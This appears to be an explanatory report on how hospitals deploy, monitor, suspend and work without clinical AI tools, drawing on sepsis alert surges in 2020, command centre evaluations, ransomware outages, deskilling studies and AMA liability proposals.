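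Unions have also started to negotiate over such tools before hospitals introduce them. In October 2024, nurses at 17 HCA hospitals ratified contracts that give them a say in how the company implements new technology, according to Becker's Hospital Review. HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff, describes AI provisions in other nurses' contracts and labour disputes.

These contracts have not ended the conflict at HCA. Nurses called a protest in Tampa for 2 December 2026 to demand that the company drop Palantir, and WGCU's *Nurses from HCA facilities to protest use of Palantir app* (2026) reports their claim that the app is meant to cut staff. Nurses at the Asheville protest also condemned Palantir's work for US immigration enforcement and the armed forces, and improving Timpani would not address that objection.

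HCA describes the program as a "rules-based logic algorithm", which would make some faults easier to fix than a sepsis model's. Managers can read a rule and change it if they know which rule produced the schedule and have permission to edit it.

### How a command centre assigns beds

A hospital command centre brings together the people who manage beds, staff and patient transfers, and gives them nearly live data from across the hospital. The basic forecast is simple:

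beds needed = beds occupied now + expected admissions − expected discharges

The timing of admissions and discharges makes managing beds harder. Suppose an 800-bed hospital has 770 patients at 8 a.m. and expects 110 admissions and 95 discharges by the evening. It should end the day with 785 patients and 15 free beds. But if it admits 60 patients by 2 p.m. and discharges only 25, it needs 805 beds that afternoon, even though the evening forecast is correct.

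The centre's staff decide who gets the next free bed and on which ward. They can't discharge patients, because a physician must judge that a patient is well enough to leave. They can chase the medicines or transport that a patient is waiting for. When the forecast is wrong, patients wait in the emergency department, or the hospital cancels planned operations to free beds.

Bradford Royal Infirmary, an 800-bed hospital in northern England, opened the National Health Service's first AI command centre in November 2019. Digital Health's *Bradford Teaching Hospitals to scale ‘wall of analytics’ with new command centre* (2018) reported hopes of shorter stays, fewer cancelled operations and less need for extra beds. In its announcement, *Bradford Teaching Hospitals Set to Transform Care with Command Centre* (2019), the supplier, GE HealthCare, promised shorter waits.

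*Implementing an artificial intelligence command centre in the NHS* (Johnson, McCrorie and colleagues, 2024) describes a room where up to 30 non-clinical staff sit facing eight large screens. They answer phones, use their own departments' computer systems and talk to the teams around them, while a senior clinician or manager supports their decisions. Command centre software flags possible delays and safety problems, using either simple rules or machine learning.

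### What the Bradford evaluation found

Johnson and colleagues analysed patient records from January 2018 to August 2021, observed the centre for 72 hours and interviewed 15 of the hospital's staff. They compared the hospital with Huddersfield Royal Infirmary, 15 miles away, which had no plans for a command centre when the study began.

Deaths and readmissions fell slightly in Bradford, but Mebrahtu (2023) found no significant effect on sepsis after surgery. Johnson and colleagues could not attribute any improvement in safety or patient flow to the centre and found no noticeable advantage over Huddersfield. The quality of Bradford's data mostly got worse.

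The method looks for a break in a trend. In its simplest form, the model is

outcome = a + b × month + c × (1 after opening, 0 before) + d × months since opening

Here c is the sudden change when the command centre opened, and d is the change in the trend afterwards. Bradford had 22 months of data from before the opening and 22 from after, but only about four of the later months came before the pandemic. Both c and d therefore combine the effects of the command centre with those of COVID-19, and they can't be reliably separated using Bradford's data alone.

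Huddersfield could not serve as a control for the pandemic's effects, even though the pandemic hit both hospitals, because it copied parts of Bradford's approach in its own pandemic response. If Bradford's centre cut waiting times by ten minutes and Huddersfield's imitation cut them by six, the comparison would show a benefit of only four minutes. Huddersfield's decision is mild evidence that its managers thought the idea was useful.

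The pandemic is only part of the explanation. Staff also found that the records were often late, incomplete or inconsistent with what the wards reported, so they had to check several systems before acting. When a patient leaves a bed, the screen shows it as occupied until somebody updates the record. Busy nurses have a reason to delay that update, because a ward that reports an empty bed promptly gets its next patient sooner.

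Some front-line staff felt watched and feared that the centre would interfere. They thought their ward should handle certain problems itself, regardless of what the screens showed. Johnson and colleagues found that the centre needed compromise and goodwill to be effective, which suggests that a formal right to overrule a ward would not have been enough.

Before it switched on the screens, Bradford had also started a programme to change how patients moved through the hospital. When the researchers treated the technology as the only change, they found no significant difference in safety or patient flow before and after it. In their review of command centres in other industries, they warn against crediting the room and its equipment for gains that may come from new processes. The hospital had planned further support after the launch to help staff adapt, but the pandemic disrupted it.

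Johnson and colleagues still call the project a successful implementation, because staff strongly believed that the centre had helped them through the pandemic. Three of the ten researchers worked at a research institute based in the hospital, but they reported the weak results plainly. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the hospital got the centre working and its staff valued it. It is still unknown whether the centre reduced patients' waiting times.

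### Cleveland Clinic's own account

Cleveland Clinic, a large US health system, is more positive about the command centre it built with Palantir. One tool shows nurse managers which beds are free. Another shows how many nurses each unit has and projects staffing for the shift, week or month. Both run at the main campus and three other hospitals. Nelita Iuppa, a senior nursing leader at Cleveland Clinic, says the project has "significantly improved" how nurse leaders work with the 24-hour central staffing team.

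The praise from Cleveland comes from someone who helps run the service, and it concerns cooperation between staff rather than waiting times. There was also no comparison hospital. Bradford's staff were enthusiastic too, but the statistics did not confirm that patients had benefited, so the praise from Cleveland is weak evidence that patients there have benefited.

A better study would follow several hospitals that opened command centres at different times, as Kaiser's study did with its alert programme. It would also need to record when each hospital changed its discharge rules or added staff. Otherwise, like the Bradford study, it would have difficulty separating the effects of the technology from those of the reorganisation.

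### Tools that hospitals have dropped

Some hospitals have dropped AI tools for reasons other than bad predictions. Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports that technology chiefs are abandoning tools that patients ignored or that Epic's record system had made redundant. Examples include a virtual navigator at Baptist Health and AI cameras meant to help prevent falls at Renown, a health system in Nevada. The navigator was probably the one patients ignored, since cameras need no response from them.

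A tool that still works well can become redundant once the record system has a similar feature, because keeping a separate product means another contract to manage and another screen for nurses to watch. Dropping a camera system is fairly simple, but a hospital that has moved 30 people into a command centre would have to decide again who assigns its beds.

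## When the pandemic changed the patients

Even when a hospital wants to keep a tool and the software runs as designed, its warnings can become less useful if patients no longer resemble those in the model's training data. This seems to have happened to sepsis alerts within a few weeks in early 2020, when COVID-19 patients filled the wards. The University of Michigan responded by switching off the Epic Sepsis Model.

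### A worked example of dataset shift

Dataset shift is a change in patients, practice or records that makes a model's past performance a poor guide to its present performance. For example, a hypothetical hospital has 1,000 patients, of whom 50 have sepsis and 100 have a fever. A simple tool flags all 100 patients with a fever, 40 of whom have sepsis.

Then a virus arrives that causes fever but not sepsis. The number of patients with a fever doubles, while the number with sepsis stays the same.

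| | Before the virus | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients flagged | 100 | 200 |
| Flagged patients who have sepsis | 40 | 40 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| AUC | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Nurses now make twice as many trips to find the same 40 patients, but a committee that looks only at sensitivity and AUC might think the tool is fine.

In this example, the share of patients without sepsis who are wrongly flagged has risen from 6% to 17%, because fever has become weaker evidence of sepsis. Sepsis itself has not become rarer. Real models use many facts besides fever, so a doubling of fevers would usually reduce their accuracy less.

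In a 2021 letter to a medical journal, *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues group the causes of dataset shift into changes in technology, in patients and settings, and in behaviour. Many of these changes start inside the hospital. In a supplement to the letter, they describe a model for predicting deaths in intensive care that suddenly became less accurate after a switch to data software that recorded identical measurements differently. They also cite a study in which, for up to 86% of laboratory tests, the timing of the order mattered more to a predictive model than the result. If managers add a blood test to the standard admission orders, risk scores could therefore rise even though no patient is sicker.

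### April 2020 in Michigan

Michigan's nurses were the first to notice the rise in sepsis alerts, which they said had reached levels that felt "untenable", according to *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, a summary from the University of Michigan's health policy institute (IHPI). The hospital's committee for clinical AI switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after the hospital admitted its first COVID-19 patient.

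Karandeep Singh, who had helped test the model's accuracy, chaired the committee. He also co-wrote the letter and a later study of alert numbers, so the main accounts of the decision come from someone who helped make it.

Finlayson and colleagues attribute the surge to dataset shift. COVID-19 had changed the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. They don't mention a replacement for the model, so nurses and physicians presumably went back to looking for sepsis without it. The loss was limited, because only 12% of the patients the model flagged before the pandemic had sepsis.

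### Alerts in 24 hospitals

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts that Epic's model would generate at a threshold of 6, with at most one per patient per day. The hospitals belonged to four health systems, in Michigan, New York, Boston and St Louis.

| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients flagged |
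| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Week of the first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| One week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| Two weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| Three weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| Five weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the number of patients fell by 35% and the number of alerts rose by 43%. A nurse with five average patients would have gone from one alert every two days to one every day.

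Wong and colleagues did not test whether the model became less accurate, and these figures don't show that it did. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. If the missing patients had all been healthy enough never to trigger an alert, the same 953 alerts a day among 6,634 patients would have raised the share flagged to 14%, so cancellations alone can't explain the rise to 21%. The other 410 alerts a day must have come from sicker patients, false alarms caused by COVID-19, or both. More than a quarter of patients hospitalised with COVID-19 in the first wave died or needed a transfer to intensive care, so many of the alerts may have correctly identified people in danger.

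Wong and colleagues point out that many hospitals built their sepsis workflows around bacterial infections. Antibiotics don't treat a virus, so even an accurate warning could have led staff to start the wrong treatment. Michigan's decision to suspend the alerts was probably sensible whether the model or the response was at fault, especially as nurses had little time to spare.

### What a hospital needs to suspend a tool

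At Michigan, nurses' complaints prompted the decision, and the published accounts don't mention a preset limit on alerts. Complaints are valuable because nurses can tell when warnings stop matching their patients' condition. Finlayson and colleagues say that hospitals must make such concerns easy to report and tell those who report them what happened next. But nurses in a crisis may not have time to complain, or may ignore the alerts instead.

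A hospital should therefore also monitor the number of alerts and the share of patients flagged. Neither measure requires working out which patients really had sepsis. In the eight weeks before the first COVID-19 case, the 24 hospitals together had 863 to 983 alerts a day and flagged 9% or 10% of patients. One week after the first case, the number of alerts was still normal because there were fewer patients, but the share flagged had risen to 11%. After two weeks, both measures were clearly outside their usual range.

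A limit of 1,000 alerts a day would therefore have prompted a review about a week before Michigan acted. A single hospital would need a wider margin, because its numbers vary more from week to week. Some variation is also routine. In *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare* (Owens, Griffen and Damaraju, 2025), a clinical informatics specialist says that predictions always drift, even between Monday and Friday.

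Someone must also have the authority to act when the number passes the limit. *Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers*, a framework for AI heart tests, recommends naming a clinical owner and setting monitoring criteria in advance, which may include an increase in false alarms. A committee that meets monthly could have missed the entire rise from 9% to 21%. It would make sense to let the clinical owner suspend the alerts immediately and have the committee review the decision afterwards. The owner would also need a way to reach someone in IT who knows how to switch them off.

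The hospital must then tell every affected ward that the alerts have stopped and what staff should do instead. Otherwise, a nurse might assume that a patient without an alert is safe. If the alerts normally go to a pharmacist or a rapid response nurse, that person needs another way to find patients.

A hospital that suspends the alerts can keep the model scoring patients without showing staff the scores, and compare those scores with what happens to the patients. This second silent period can also show how many alerts to expect after a restart, an estimate that *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* recommends making before a first launch. The hospital should restart the alerts only if enough of them would be right and staff would have time to answer them.

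### Switching off, retuning and retraining

Switching a tool off is quick and stops the false alarms, but it also stops the correct warnings, so the risk is greater with a good tool than with a weak one. In the fever example, the hospital would lose early notice of up to 40 patients with sepsis. A suspension can also last for months if nobody sets a date to review it.

Retuning keeps the model but changes how the hospital uses its scores. The simplest way is to raise the alert threshold. Suppose a higher threshold in the fever example flags only 60 patients, 24 of whom have sepsis. Positive predictive value is back at 40%, but the tool now misses 26 cases instead of 10. The hospital may also forget to lower the threshold once the virus has gone. Another form of retuning, recalibration, corrects the risk the tool displays. A patient with a fever had a 40% chance of sepsis before the virus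 and has a 20% chance after it, so the tool should now display 20%. Recalibration makes the displayed risk accurate, but it doesn't help the tool distinguish a viral fever from a bacterial one.

Retraining could help with that, because it re-estimates the model's weights using data from newer patients. But it needs enough cases with known outcomes, and a few weeks of COVID-19 admissions provide very few compared with the 405,000 encounters Epic used for version 1. The new model might also fit the first wave well and then fail when planned operations resume. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, advises developers to find the cause of a decline before choosing a remedy, and to repeat all pre-launch tests after changing the model.

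Retraining works better when patients change slowly. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* applied a sepsis model trained on intensive care patients from 2008–2010 to patients from 2017–2019. The study estimated that, for every 100 patients, the old model would miss one more case and raise seven more false alarms than it had originally. A model adapted with a specialised technique missed about as many cases as one retrained in the ordinary way on data up to 2016. With a change this gradual, a hospital would have time to collect new cases and test the new model properly.

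### How many hospitals would notice

In 2024, only about 3% of US hospitals with predictive AI reported that they monitored none of their models after launch. Another 18% answered "don't know", and the rest reported monitoring at least some models. These figures come from *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), the federal brief that also provided the national figures on testing.

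Interviews are much less reassuring. Owens and colleagues spoke to 21 clinicians, computer scientists and other experts, and found no example of a well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining AI, even at large academic hospitals. One senior informatics officer said that about five years earlier "we weren't monitoring anything", and that the hospital then began by checking each model once a year. Another interviewee had worked at an institution where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months. A researcher found the fault by chance, because the data made no sense.

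Both sets of findings can be true. A hospital that checks each model once a year can truthfully say in a survey that it monitors them, but an annual check would probably have missed the start of the pandemic. The 21 interviewees aren't a representative sample, though, and some hospitals may do better.

Some hospitals may not know whom to ask for help. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024.

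Research offers hospitals limited guidance. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviewed empirical studies of how clinical AI performs and how hospitals oversee it after development, and included only 18. Few of these covered live monitoring, and many concerned radiology. The review found that hospitals could act on monitoring more easily when they had linked it to a way of correcting problems. Reporting results separately for different groups of patients would also help, because a good average can hide a decline in one group.

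### When treatment hides the result

Monitoring accuracy is particularly difficult when a tool works well. Suppose a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure. Without warnings, 50 of 1,000 patients would develop it. The model flags 100 patients, including 40 of those 50, and prompt treatment prevents the problem in 20 of them. A later check finds low blood pressure after only 20 of the 100 alerts, so positive predictive value seems to have dropped from 40% to 20%.

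This is the same drop as in the fever example, but here the model is as accurate as ever and has helped 20 patients. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes this as a model becoming a "victim of its own success". A committee that looked only at positive predictive value might switch off a useful tool, or retrain it on data in which high-risk patients appear safer than they are. The number of alerts would help tell the two cases apart, since it doubles in the fever example but doesn't change here.

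Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the problem. When the probability of treatment rose by 16 percentage points, measured sensitivity was about 40% too low and measured positive predictive value about 65% too low, although the model had not changed. They propose a correction:

true positive predictive value = observed value − (change in the outcome rate caused by the tool ÷ share of patients flagged)

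In the blood pressure example, the tool reduces the outcome rate from 5% to 3%, a change of −0.02, and flags 10% of patients. The corrected value is 0.20 − (−0.02 ÷ 0.10) = 0.40, which is right.

The correction worked well in the simulations, but a real hospital doesn't know how many cases the tool prevented. It must estimate this from the effect of the treatment, and can't be sure it has accounted for every difference between treated and untreated patients. The method also allows only one prediction per patient, so it doesn't yet suit sepsis models that update their scores every few minutes. The share of unflagged patients who become ill is easier to use, because treatment prompted by alerts doesn't affect it. It can reveal an increase in missed cases, but not in false alarms.

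Treatment can also make a sepsis alert look more accurate than it is. If an alert leads a physician to order a culture and antibiotics for a COVID-19 patient with failing lungs, that patient may then meet the common definition of sepsis. A false alarm for bacterial sepsis could therefore be recorded as correct.

The most direct solution is to hide the alerts for a few randomly chosen patients, as MetroHealth did for half of the patients in its trial. Ansari and colleagues object that this becomes ethically difficult once staff rely on the tool, because a hidden alert could have helped someone. This method is also slow. Before the pandemic, Epic's model flagged about 22 patients a day at Michigan. Hiding 5% of the alerts would give about 30 hidden alerts a month, of which roughly four would be right. If the model's accuracy halved, only two would be right, a difference that could easily be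 due to chance. A hidden group is therefore more useful for detecting slow changes over a year or more, while alert counts and nurses' reports are much better for catching sudden ones.

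## Outages and cyberattacks: working when the tool is gone

When the University of Michigan switched off its sepsis alerts in 2020, nurses could still open a patient's record and read the latest blood results. An outage or cyberattack can cut off the alerts and the record at once, without warning, and staff may not know when they will be restored.

### What stops, and in what order

Suppose the hospital from the first example, where a woman of 70 develops sepsis after a bowel operation, loses its electronic health record at midnight. The nurse still measures the woman's pulse at two in the morning but writes it on paper, and the laboratory has to phone the ward with her blood count. Neither reaches the model, so it can't produce a new score and no warning appears. If the phones run on the same network as the record, the nurse may also have trouble reaching the physician.

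When a hospital's computers go down, the jobs it built around alerts become harder or impossible to do. Kaiser Permanente's remote nurses would have no alerts to review and no charts to read. Duke's rapid response nurses would lose their list of patients but could still walk to the emergency department. In San Diego, where the alert goes to the patient's own nurse, that nurse would still be at the bedside. Kaiser's programme has the best evidence that it saves lives, but it is probably the hardest of the three to run without a computer.

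A smaller fault may stop only the model, as probably happened during some of the 29 hours Sepsis Watch was down in its pilot. Staff then lose the warnings but can still look up everything else.

### Old scores on the screen

If the screen goes blank, the nurse at least knows that something is wrong. But suppose the link between the record and the model breaks at 10 a.m., and the screen keeps showing each patient's last score. One patient's score is 3, below the alert threshold of 6. By 2 p.m. her blood pressure has dropped, but the score is still 3. A nurse who trusts it may check on her later than a nurse with no tool would.

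Staff may also take a long time to notice that alerts have stopped. Before the pandemic, Epic's model flagged about 22 new patients a day at Michigan, or 5.5 every six hours. If alerts arrive at random but at a steady average rate,

chance of no alerts in a period = e^(−expected number of alerts)

Six hours without an alert anywhere in the hospital would then happen by chance only 0.4% of the time, so someone watching the total could be fairly sure of a fault. But a ward that normally gets one alert every two days has an 88% chance of getting no alerts in six hours even when the tool is working, so its nurses couldn't tell from the lack of alerts that it had failed.

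It is safer for the software to check how old its data are. A model that updates every 20 minutes should have produced three new scores within an hour. If it hasn't, the screen could replace the old score with a message that the tool is down. The check needs to cover each input separately, because a model can keep producing new scores on schedule while still using yesterday's blood count.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

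On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty software update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Technicians had to repair each one by hand. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on US hospitals from the outside, using a system they had built to detect ransomware attacks.

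Every three hours, the system probed the internet addresses of hospitals that use Epic's record. It counted a hospital as disrupted if the number of addresses that answered was at least two standard deviations from the previous two weeks' average. Every two and a half hours, it also tested the connections through which other software requests data from the record. An outside vendor's AI tool may depend on such a connection.

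The researchers found disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Routine outages can't explain much of that total, because connections to records failed about six times a day in the two weeks before the update and 128 times on the day itself.

Four researchers then worked out what the nearly 1,100 affected services were for:

| Purpose | Services | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direct patient care | 239 | Portals for viewing records, fetal monitoring, access to scans |
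| Hospital operations | 169 | Staff schedules, patient flow systems, printers |
| Research | 58 | Clinical trial databases |
| Not relevant or not identified | 631 | Software still in testing, donation pages |

Most services recovered within six hours, but about 8% were down for more than two days. A server's failure to respond to outside requests is good but imperfect evidence that staff couldn't use it, and the method has difficulty detecting cloud services and systems behind firewalls. Tully and colleagues did not measure harm to patients. On the day of the outage, the American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) reported that some hospitals had delayed, diverted or cancelled procedures.

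### Five weeks without the record at Ascension

Ransomware locks an organisation out of its systems until it pays or rebuilds them. Ascension, a Catholic health system with 140 hospitals, detected an attack on 8 May 2024. An employee had accidentally downloaded a malicious file, according to Ascension's *Cybersecurity Event Update*. Staff lost access to electronic health records, some phones, and systems for ordering tests and medicines. The first region regained its records by 29 May and the last regions by 14 June, 37 days after the attack. Healthcare Dive (2024) reported that all systems were back online by 20 June.

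During the Ascension cyberattack, ambulances in several cities took patients to other hospitals. In Wichita, Kansas, the emergency service diverted all ambulance calls from Ascension's hospitals for about a day, according to Fortune (2024). Doctors at an Ascension hospital in Detroit told Michigan Public that they were sending patients with major heart attacks to other hospitals (*"It's causing chaos." What Ascension cyberattack means for Michigan hospitals*, 2024).

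KFF Health News' *Experts*, based on interviews with more than a dozen Ascension doctors and nurses, describes errors and delays inside the hospitals. A Detroit emergency physician said a man received a narcotic meant for another patient after a paperwork mix-up and needed a ventilator. A nurse in Michigan said a woman with low blood sugar died after staff waited four hours for lab results that never came. In Wichita, intensive care nurse Lisa Watson nearly gave a patient the wrong medicine because she couldn't scan it as usual.

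Privacy laws prevented the reporters from checking these accounts against patients' records, and Ascension said it was confident in the quality of its care. The accounts also can't show how much more common such errors were than in a normal month. But they are plausible, because the attack had left staff without the scanners and other automatic checks meant to catch such mistakes.

Watson had used paper charts for about half of her career, so she knew how to work with them. She said hospitals once had systems for getting paper orders to other departments quickly, and that "those have all gone away". Ascension could hand out paper forms within hours, but it could not quickly rebuild the workflow that had made them safe.

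### Deaths, and crowding next door

*Hacked to Pieces?* (Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay, 2026) gives better evidence on harm by linking a database of many ransomware attacks on hospitals to Medicare claims. According to its abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026), the number of patients treated fell by 17–24% in the first week and recovered within three weeks. Among patients already in hospital when an attack began, deaths in hospital rose by 34–38%. If 30 in 1,000 such patients would normally die, about 41 would die during an attack.

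Once an attack starts, ambulances take some of the sickest people elsewhere, so new patients are no longer comparable with earlier ones. Studying patients who were already in the hospital avoids this bias. But the rise in deaths reflects the loss of orders, results and records all at once, and losing only an AI alert would presumably do far less damage.

A cyberattack on one hospital can also strain its neighbours. Dameff, Tully and colleagues (2023) studied two emergency departments near a health system that was under attack for a month, in *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US*. Visits rose from 6,114 in the period before the attack to 7,039 during the attack and recovery. Ambulance arrivals and waiting times also increased, and more patients left without being seen. AI alerts at a neighbouring hospital would still work, but the same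 nurses would have to answer more of them.

Cyberattacks also disrupted several US hospitals in autumn 2026. A hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, diverted critical patients and moved to paper while it replaced its computers and network, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026). A week later, the health system that runs New Mexico's only top-level trauma centre cancelled clinic appointments and diverted ambulances, according to EMS1's *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (2026).

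Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire postponed elective care during an outage. DysruptionHub's *Monadnock Community Hospital in New Hampshire diverts ambulances amid suspected cyber incident* (2026) linked the outage to a possible attack. The hospital began diverting ambulances on 9 November and was still diverting them on 3 December. That day, EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026) reported that another hospital, Cheshire Medical Center, had asked crews to take non-critical patients elsewhere when it was safe. The health sector already had the largest share of ransomware attacks on critical US infrastructure in 2023, so these cases alone are not evidence that attackers used AI.

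There is very little direct evidence on what happens to hospitals' own AI tools in an outage. Tully and colleagues did not count AI tools separately and say only that physicians probably lost access to decision support at many hospitals. The clinicians at Ascension talked about medicines, orders and laboratory results, not about missing predictions. This may mean that losing AI tools mattered little compared with the other losses, or that nobody asked about them. The Ascension attack came before many hospitals had adopted AI note-taking, so a similar attack now could disrupt more AI-dependent work.

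### A downtime procedure for an AI tool

A downtime procedure is the planned way of working when a computer system is unavailable. If staff have come to depend on an AI tool, the procedure needs a fallback rule for the work the tool did. The right rule depends mainly on how long the work can wait:

| Task | How long it can wait | Possible fallback | What may run short |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis alerts | Not at all | Nurses calculate a simple warning score by hand and call a named person | Nurses' time |
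| Choosing mammograms for a second reading | Days | Postpone reading, then have two radiologists read each one | Radiologists |
| Note-taking | Hours | Clinicians write their own notes | Time between appointments |
| Staff scheduling | Until the current schedule ends | Managers work from a printed schedule | Managers who can plan one by hand |

Fallbacks can require a lot of staff time. If a nurse needs two minutes to work out a warning score, scoring 30 patients every four hours takes six hours of nursing time a day. In Sweden's breast screening trial, two radiologists read any mammogram that had no AI score, which was easy because this affected only 0.7% of women. If the AI failed for everyone, the programme would need about 79% more readings, and a hospital that had already reduced its radiology staff couldn't provide them for long.

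A hospital that can't add staff can reduce the work. At least 125 staff at one Ascension hospital in Michigan signed a petition asking managers to temporarily cut elective surgery and non-emergency admissions. A procedure could name in advance who may order such a cut and after how many hours.

During an outage, somebody must tell the wards that the tool is unavailable, just as when a hospital suspends one. The procedure should say how that person will reach the wards if phones and email are down. That person should also make sure that old scores disappear from any screens that still work.

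Ascension said its teams had trained for such disruptions, but Marvin Ruckle, a nurse in one of its neonatal units, said he had no training for the attack. Both could be true if the training covered only short outages. John Clark, a pharmacy leader at the University of Michigan's health system, told KFF Health News that most emergency plans assume one to three days. But *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, an article on the CrowdStrike incident, reports that hospitals use downtime procedures for more than 24 days on average after a successful attack. Hospitals should therefore practise at least one long outage, including how to schedule staff for the second week and when to start cancelling operations.

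Once the systems return, staff have to enter what they wrote on paper. Ascension warned patients that information from the downtime might be missing from their online records while it caught up. An AI model that restarts during this period works from incomplete data. It could also treat old data as new, for example if a nurse enters Tuesday's fever on Friday and the software records Friday's date. The hospital should keep the scores hidden until recent measurements are complete, and treat the restart as another silent period.

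### Can staff still do the work unaided?

A fallback rule works only if staff can still do the job without AI. The best-known evidence that they may not be able to comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen as the doctor works.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool then switched on or off automatically depending on the date. The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

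| | Colonoscopies | Share with at least one adenoma |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days without it | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, on days with it | 734 | 25.3% |

The 6-percentage-point drop on days without AI was statistically significant (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points) and remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists who are used to AI become less motivated and focused without it.

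But detection with AI was also lower than before AI was introduced, although that difference was not significant after adjustment. Two explanations fit all three figures. The endoscopists may have lost some skill, with the AI making up for about half the loss. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, in which case the endoscopists' skill may not have changed and the AI raised detection by about three percentage points.

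The mix of patients may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers didn't know why more than a third of the patients were having the examination, which limits how well they could adjust for such a change. Venet Osmani, an AI researcher quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), cautioned against blaming AI alone. The number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, barely changed.

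A later Norwegian trial found no clear loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. Experienced endoscopists found growths of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. Less experienced endoscopists found them in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%, but the difference between the first and last periods disappeared after adjustment.

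This is reassuring but not conclusive. The results for experienced endoscopists are uncertain enough to allow for a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. These endoscopists also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues also found no decline in detection without AI, though Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of extra experience could have hidden a loss. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not show how large or lasting the effects are.

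Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may be temporary. They tested endoscopists after taking the AI away, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. Staff on the first day of an outage are more like the Polish endoscopists, because they had the tool the day before. If the loss is temporary, the first days of an outage would be the riskiest, and performance would then recover.

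None of these studies tested nurses looking for sepsis or managers planning a schedule, and colonoscopy may be a poor guide to either. A hospital could test its own staff by copying the Polish centres and switching a tool off on some days, which would also give staff regular practice. But if AI raises adenoma detection by 8 percentage points, as a meta-analysis of 20 trials found, keeping one day in ten free of AI would leave about 8 more patients in every 1,000 with an undetected adenoma. A patient whose sepsis is missed could die within hours, so practising for the loss of sepsis alerts would be safer with simulated patients.

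## Who answers for acting on an algorithm's output

Staff who can still do the work without a tool are also better able to notice when it is wrong. But a physician still has to follow an alert or override it, and either choice can harm the patient. The family may then blame the physician, the hospital or the company that built the tool. How courts and regulators divide the blame affects how staff treat later alerts. Some emergency physicians at Duke feared lawsuits as soon as the sepsis calls began.

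### What the American Medical Association wants

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' organisation in the US, published a framework on liability for clinical AI on 29 October 2026. It splits responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The AMA's general principle is that whoever is best placed to understand a tool's risks and prevent harm should be accountable (Tanner, 2026, *The liability battle over medical AI is coming*).

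Vaidya (2026) reports in *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* that the AMA argues physicians shouldn't have to protect patients from harm by an AI tool when they don't control how it is built or deployed. For a sepsis alert, this would probably make the developer responsible for flaws in the model and for disclosing its known weaknesses. The hospital would be responsible for testing the tool locally, setting the threshold and staffing the response, and the physician for the judgement at the bedside.

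Two weeks later, the AMA asked for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product injures a patient despite being used as intended (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance. A hospital, insurer or vendor that requires physicians to use a particular product would be responsible for the harmful errors that follow. One of the AMA's examples is a plausible treatment recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results, which the physician may have no way to check.

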